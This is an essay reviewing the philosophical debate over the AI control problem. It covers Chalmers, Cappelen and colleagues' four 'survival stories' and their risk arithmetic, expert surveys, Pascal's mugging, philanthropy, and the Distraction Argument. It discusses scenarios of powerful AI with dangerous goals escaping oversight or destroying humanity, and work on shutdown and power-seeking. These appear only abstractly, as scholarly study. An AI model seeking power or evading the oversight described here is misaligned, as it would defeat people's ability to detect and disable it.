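Even if the control problem is new and serious, philosophers might do better to leave it to engineers. People who think philosophers should work on it argue that it is philosophically interesting however unlikely superintelligence is, that philosophers can help solve it, or that the stakes justify the effort. A thought experiment can be interesting even if it describes something impossible, but the argument from the stakes requires an estimate of how likely superintelligence is and some reason to think philosophers' work would help.

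### Old questions

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that he had always thought the intelligence explosion was important both practically and philosophically. Long before computers existed, philosophers were asking what intelligence is, whether reason leads to good values, and what has a mind. The prospect of superintelligence means people may have to act on the answers. For example, someone deciding whether to have their mind copied into a computer would want to know whether they would survive it, which is a question about personal identity.

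The easiest reason to accept is that the problem is philosophically interesting, but this reason also justifies the least. Philosophers discuss Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays without expecting him to exist, and superintelligence is at least as good a subject. But an interesting subject isn't necessarily urgent, and the parts that most interest philosophers may have little to do with control. Of the nine academic philosophers in the 2012 symposium, five wrote mainly about consciousness or personal identity. Chalmers counted three articles mainly about how best to handle an intelligence explosion, written by two AI researchers and an economist.

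Philosophers have since worked on control more directly. Examples include Thornley's theorems about shutdown, Gallow's and Tarsney's results about power, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which argues that some technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", or loss of usefulness. This work has mostly clarified which conclusions follow from which assumptions, and it has corrected some influential mistakes, but it is harder to name a system in everyday use that is safer because of it.

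### Chalmers's hundred people

McDermott and Dennett thought other dangers mattered more than an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of one within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

McDermott and Dennett could restate their objection in terms of time. A philosopher who spends a year on superintelligence can't spend the same year on the ethics of climate change. Chalmers's numbers are a partial reply to this version too, because work on other subjects would change little if a hundred people left.

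He didn't say how he arrived at a hundred. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an explosion and that one explosion in ten would kill everybody. The chance of extinction is then 0.1%, or an average loss of eight million of the eight billion people alive. If a hundred people could reduce this risk by a thousandth, they would save 8,000 lives on average, or 80 each. If they could reduce it by only a millionth, they would save eight lives between them. The case therefore depends at least as much on how useful their thinking would be as on the 1% chance of an explosion.

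Chalmers admitted that thinking about the problem might not improve the outcome much, but said that nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of that thinking. That is a good reason to start investigating a neglected subject, but it becomes weaker as results come in, and by 2026 far more than a hundred people were working on AI safety. Someone choosing a subject now would need to know what one more philosopher could add.

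### Four ways to survive

The argument from the stakes also needs an estimate of the risk. Carlsmith and Dung list what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead ask how humanity might survive. They think critics too easily dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, when the critics' own confidence relies on a story of survival that may be just as speculative. They describe four:

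- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals arrives, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include rule by AI that leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

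The period under consideration is the next few thousand years, so a ban on advanced AI would have to last a very long time. Alignment doesn't require exceptionally virtuous machines, since a machine that left for outer space would do no harm. But its makers would then try to build one that stayed and did its job. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks accumulate. If it had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be about 63%.

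AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that there is no ban, given no plateau, and so on for the other two stories. If each story has an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25%. Each chance has to be conditional on the earlier failures because the failures may be linked. For example, people too competitive to agree on a ban might also be too competitive to supervise their machines properly.

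The table gives some of their examples. Each percentage before the last column is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
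| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues accept that seemingly reasonable people can disagree this much, but still think the risk is significant, at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will occur must give extremely powerful AI a 20% chance. To keep the risk below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work.

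Their arguments don't establish the 5%. They give reasons to doubt each story, and these may well rule out the strong optimist's 90%. But someone who gives every story an 80% chance gets a risk of only 0.16%. If the four chances are equal, each has to be no higher than about 53% for the risk to reach 5%, and a list of difficulties doesn't establish a number that specific.

### The critics and the replies

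Cappelen and colleagues published replies to several critics in December 2025. Svarc had argued in *Defending Alignment* that a conflict of goals need not end in destruction, and introduced the comparison between AI systems and states that seek power without wiping each other out. Svarc adds that parents need some money and influence to look after their children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in their best interests.

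Cappelen and colleagues sympathize with this, but answer that states deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful machine. They also say they wanted only to lower the probability of alignment, not to show that it would fail. This is a fair reply to Svarc, but it makes the 5% harder to defend, because that figure depends on how far they have lowered the probability.

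Dung objected that the list of survival stories might be incomplete, because many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even if people could neither align nor supervise them. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story. If it also has an even chance, the risk falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 32 only because somebody has thought of another story. So giving every story an even chance is not a neutral starting point.

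Dung argues more broadly that the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. AI can destroy humanity only if all the listed survival stories fail, but even then people might survive in some way nobody has listed, so the survival method gives an upper bound on the risk. If Carlsmith's premises all hold, catastrophe follows, but it could also happen in other ways, so his method gives a lower bound. Dung suggests using both methods and treating a lower bound that exceeds the upper one as a sign that an estimate is wrong.

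This is helpful, but the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% stops at 2070, while the moderate optimist's 6.25% covers thousands of years, so we can't conclude that the risk lies between them.

Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You might consider illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels, and if your friend stays away, it will probably be for one of those reasons. But people know a lot about why guests miss parties, and no one has any experience of surviving superintelligence.

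### What experts think

Cappelen and colleagues note that their estimates fit surveys of AI researchers. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The AI researcher Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

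O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided this problem by asking researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. They analysed 4,260 people's responses from June and July 2024. Only 3% put existential risk first, and another 4% named alignment and control. More people chose malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). In answer to another question, 87% said that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

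These results are compatible. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. A question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure how many of them take a lesser worry seriously. Both surveys also had low response rates, about 14% for the first and about 5% for the second. Neither captures what researchers thought after the progress of 2025 and 2026.

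Experts may also have different dangers in mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, included a question on the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One respondent said it was the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society. Another complained that people think the warnings are only about language models.

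There seems to be no survey of philosophers' views on AI risk from 2025 or 2026. The count from Chalmers's symposium is too old and unrepresentative to substitute for one, so it is unclear what most philosophers think of the argument. A new survey would help show whether the premises make sense and support the conclusion, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether engineers will run into a scientific barrier.

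### Small chances of enormous losses

Some people think that even a very low probability of catastrophe would justify concern. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends the rule that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI that could kill eight billion people, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

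Price infers that setting the danger aside requires extreme confidence, while asking people to look into it requires only a modest case. This seems right about whether to look into a danger, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it or whether to ban anything.

The usual objection to such reasoning is "Pascal's mugging". Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. If you think there is one chance in a billion that he can do it, refusing leads to a thousand deaths on average. If that doesn't persuade you, he can threaten more people. Nearly everyone thinks you should keep your wallet, so something must be wrong with letting tiny probabilities of vast losses determine what you do.

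Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. A 5% risk is much larger than the mugger's, and so is Chalmers's 1% chance of an intelligence explosion. But the reply works only if those probabilities are credible. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they are not, and points out that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that such calculations are very common. They think the numbers make speculation look precise and make the people who produce them look like experts.

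The criticism is fair, since nobody could set a budget using the survival stories' range of 0.01% to 66%. But unreliable estimates don't justify treating the risk as zero. Even the strong optimist's 0.01% is a thousand times the accident rate Price takes from aviation, although a risk over thousands of years isn't strictly comparable with a risk per flight. Price says that because doing nothing is also a choice, people who have to choose must work with rough probabilities.

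One way to escape the mugger is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Vredenburgh, another critic of the survival stories, describes a similar threshold's difficulty in the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should avoid any policy with a suitably high chance of very serious harm. Each new AI system might add too little risk to count, even though together they add a great deal. If a thousand systems each carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, a regulator who considered them one at a time and ignored risks that small would approve every one, even though the total risk would be about 9.5%.

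Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem but think an ideal regulator could avoid it. Society comes to depend on this year's AI systems, which makes next year's more likely, so a regulator should also count that indirect risk. If the total risk keeps growing, it must pass the threshold at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when.

### Philanthropy and philosophers' time

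Even if the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the chance that one philosopher's paper or one donor's grant will prevent it is extremely small, and Price's reply to the mugging objection doesn't address this second probability. People sensibly vote in large elections, so a tiny chance of making a difference isn't always a reason to do nothing. But voters know which candidate their vote helps, whereas research into AI safety could be useless, or could even help somebody build a dangerous system sooner.

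This matters for charity because donors have good alternatives. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most beneficial ways of giving. Thorstad reports that belief in an intelligence explosion helped shift the movement's donors away from global health and development and towards protecting the long-term future, partly by preventing a catastrophe from self-improving AI. He thinks doubts about an explosion weaken the case for this shift.

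Suppose that a health charity can save 200 lives with $1 million. A grant of the same size for AI safety would save as many people alive today, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 40 million. Nobody could tell whether a grant had lowered the risk by that much, raised it or had no effect, although so small a reduction sounds easy to achieve. Counting future generations makes the required reduction smaller still, and makes the reasoning look more like Pascal's mugging.

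If an intelligence explosion is ten times less likely than a donor thought, and explosions are the only danger, the expected benefit of the donor's grant is also ten times smaller. Thorstad's doubts are therefore important for donors whose reasoning depends on an explosion, but less so for those persuaded by Carlsmith or Dung, whose arguments don't depend on one.

His point also applies more to money than to philosophers' attention. A donor who gives up on AI safety can pay for malaria treatment instead, but a philosopher who gives up on superintelligence will probably write about another philosophical problem, and work on most of those doesn't save lives. The control problem can therefore be a reasonable choice of subject even if the stakes are not very certain, provided the philosopher has something useful to say about it.

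### Does it distract from present harms?

Many critics say that talk of superintelligence does harm, because it draws attention away from what AI is already doing to people, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating some groups unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

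- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
- AI companies get the public to concentrate on future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposed laws on AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

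Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and may also explain why more people began to worry about existential risk. Executives in other industries have long influenced policy, and tobacco and energy companies used that influence to play risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Attending to one danger also does not always mean neglecting another, since a rule about today's systems may make later ones safer too.

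The paper concedes that there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do little against a power-seeking machine. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the six-month pause in 2023, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. Its political examples are also few and date from 2023 and 2024. They show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but they don't show that such talk has had no drawbacks.

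In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument with three online experiments on 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style was consistent. Participants then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

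In both the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

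This is good evidence against the idea that reading about one danger makes people forget another. But participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas parliaments have limited time and universities have limited posts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments don't settle how such stories affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. The institutional version of the Distraction Argument therefore remains largely untested.

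Bareis and colleagues add that stories about uncontrollable AI benefit the companies that build it. A company that says its product might escape human control implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts attention and can raise the company's value. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly complained that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

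Companies also have reasons to deny the danger, since fear may drive customers away and lead politicians to pass laws. Swoboda and colleagues think a company that deliberately encouraged such fears would be taking a considerable risk. AI companies' interests are a reason to distrust what they say about their products, whether alarming or reassuring, but they are not evidence about whether Bostrom's or Chalmers's premises are true. If anything, they make it more useful for people outside the industry to examine the argument, and philosophers can do that without selling AI or needing a company's permission to publish.
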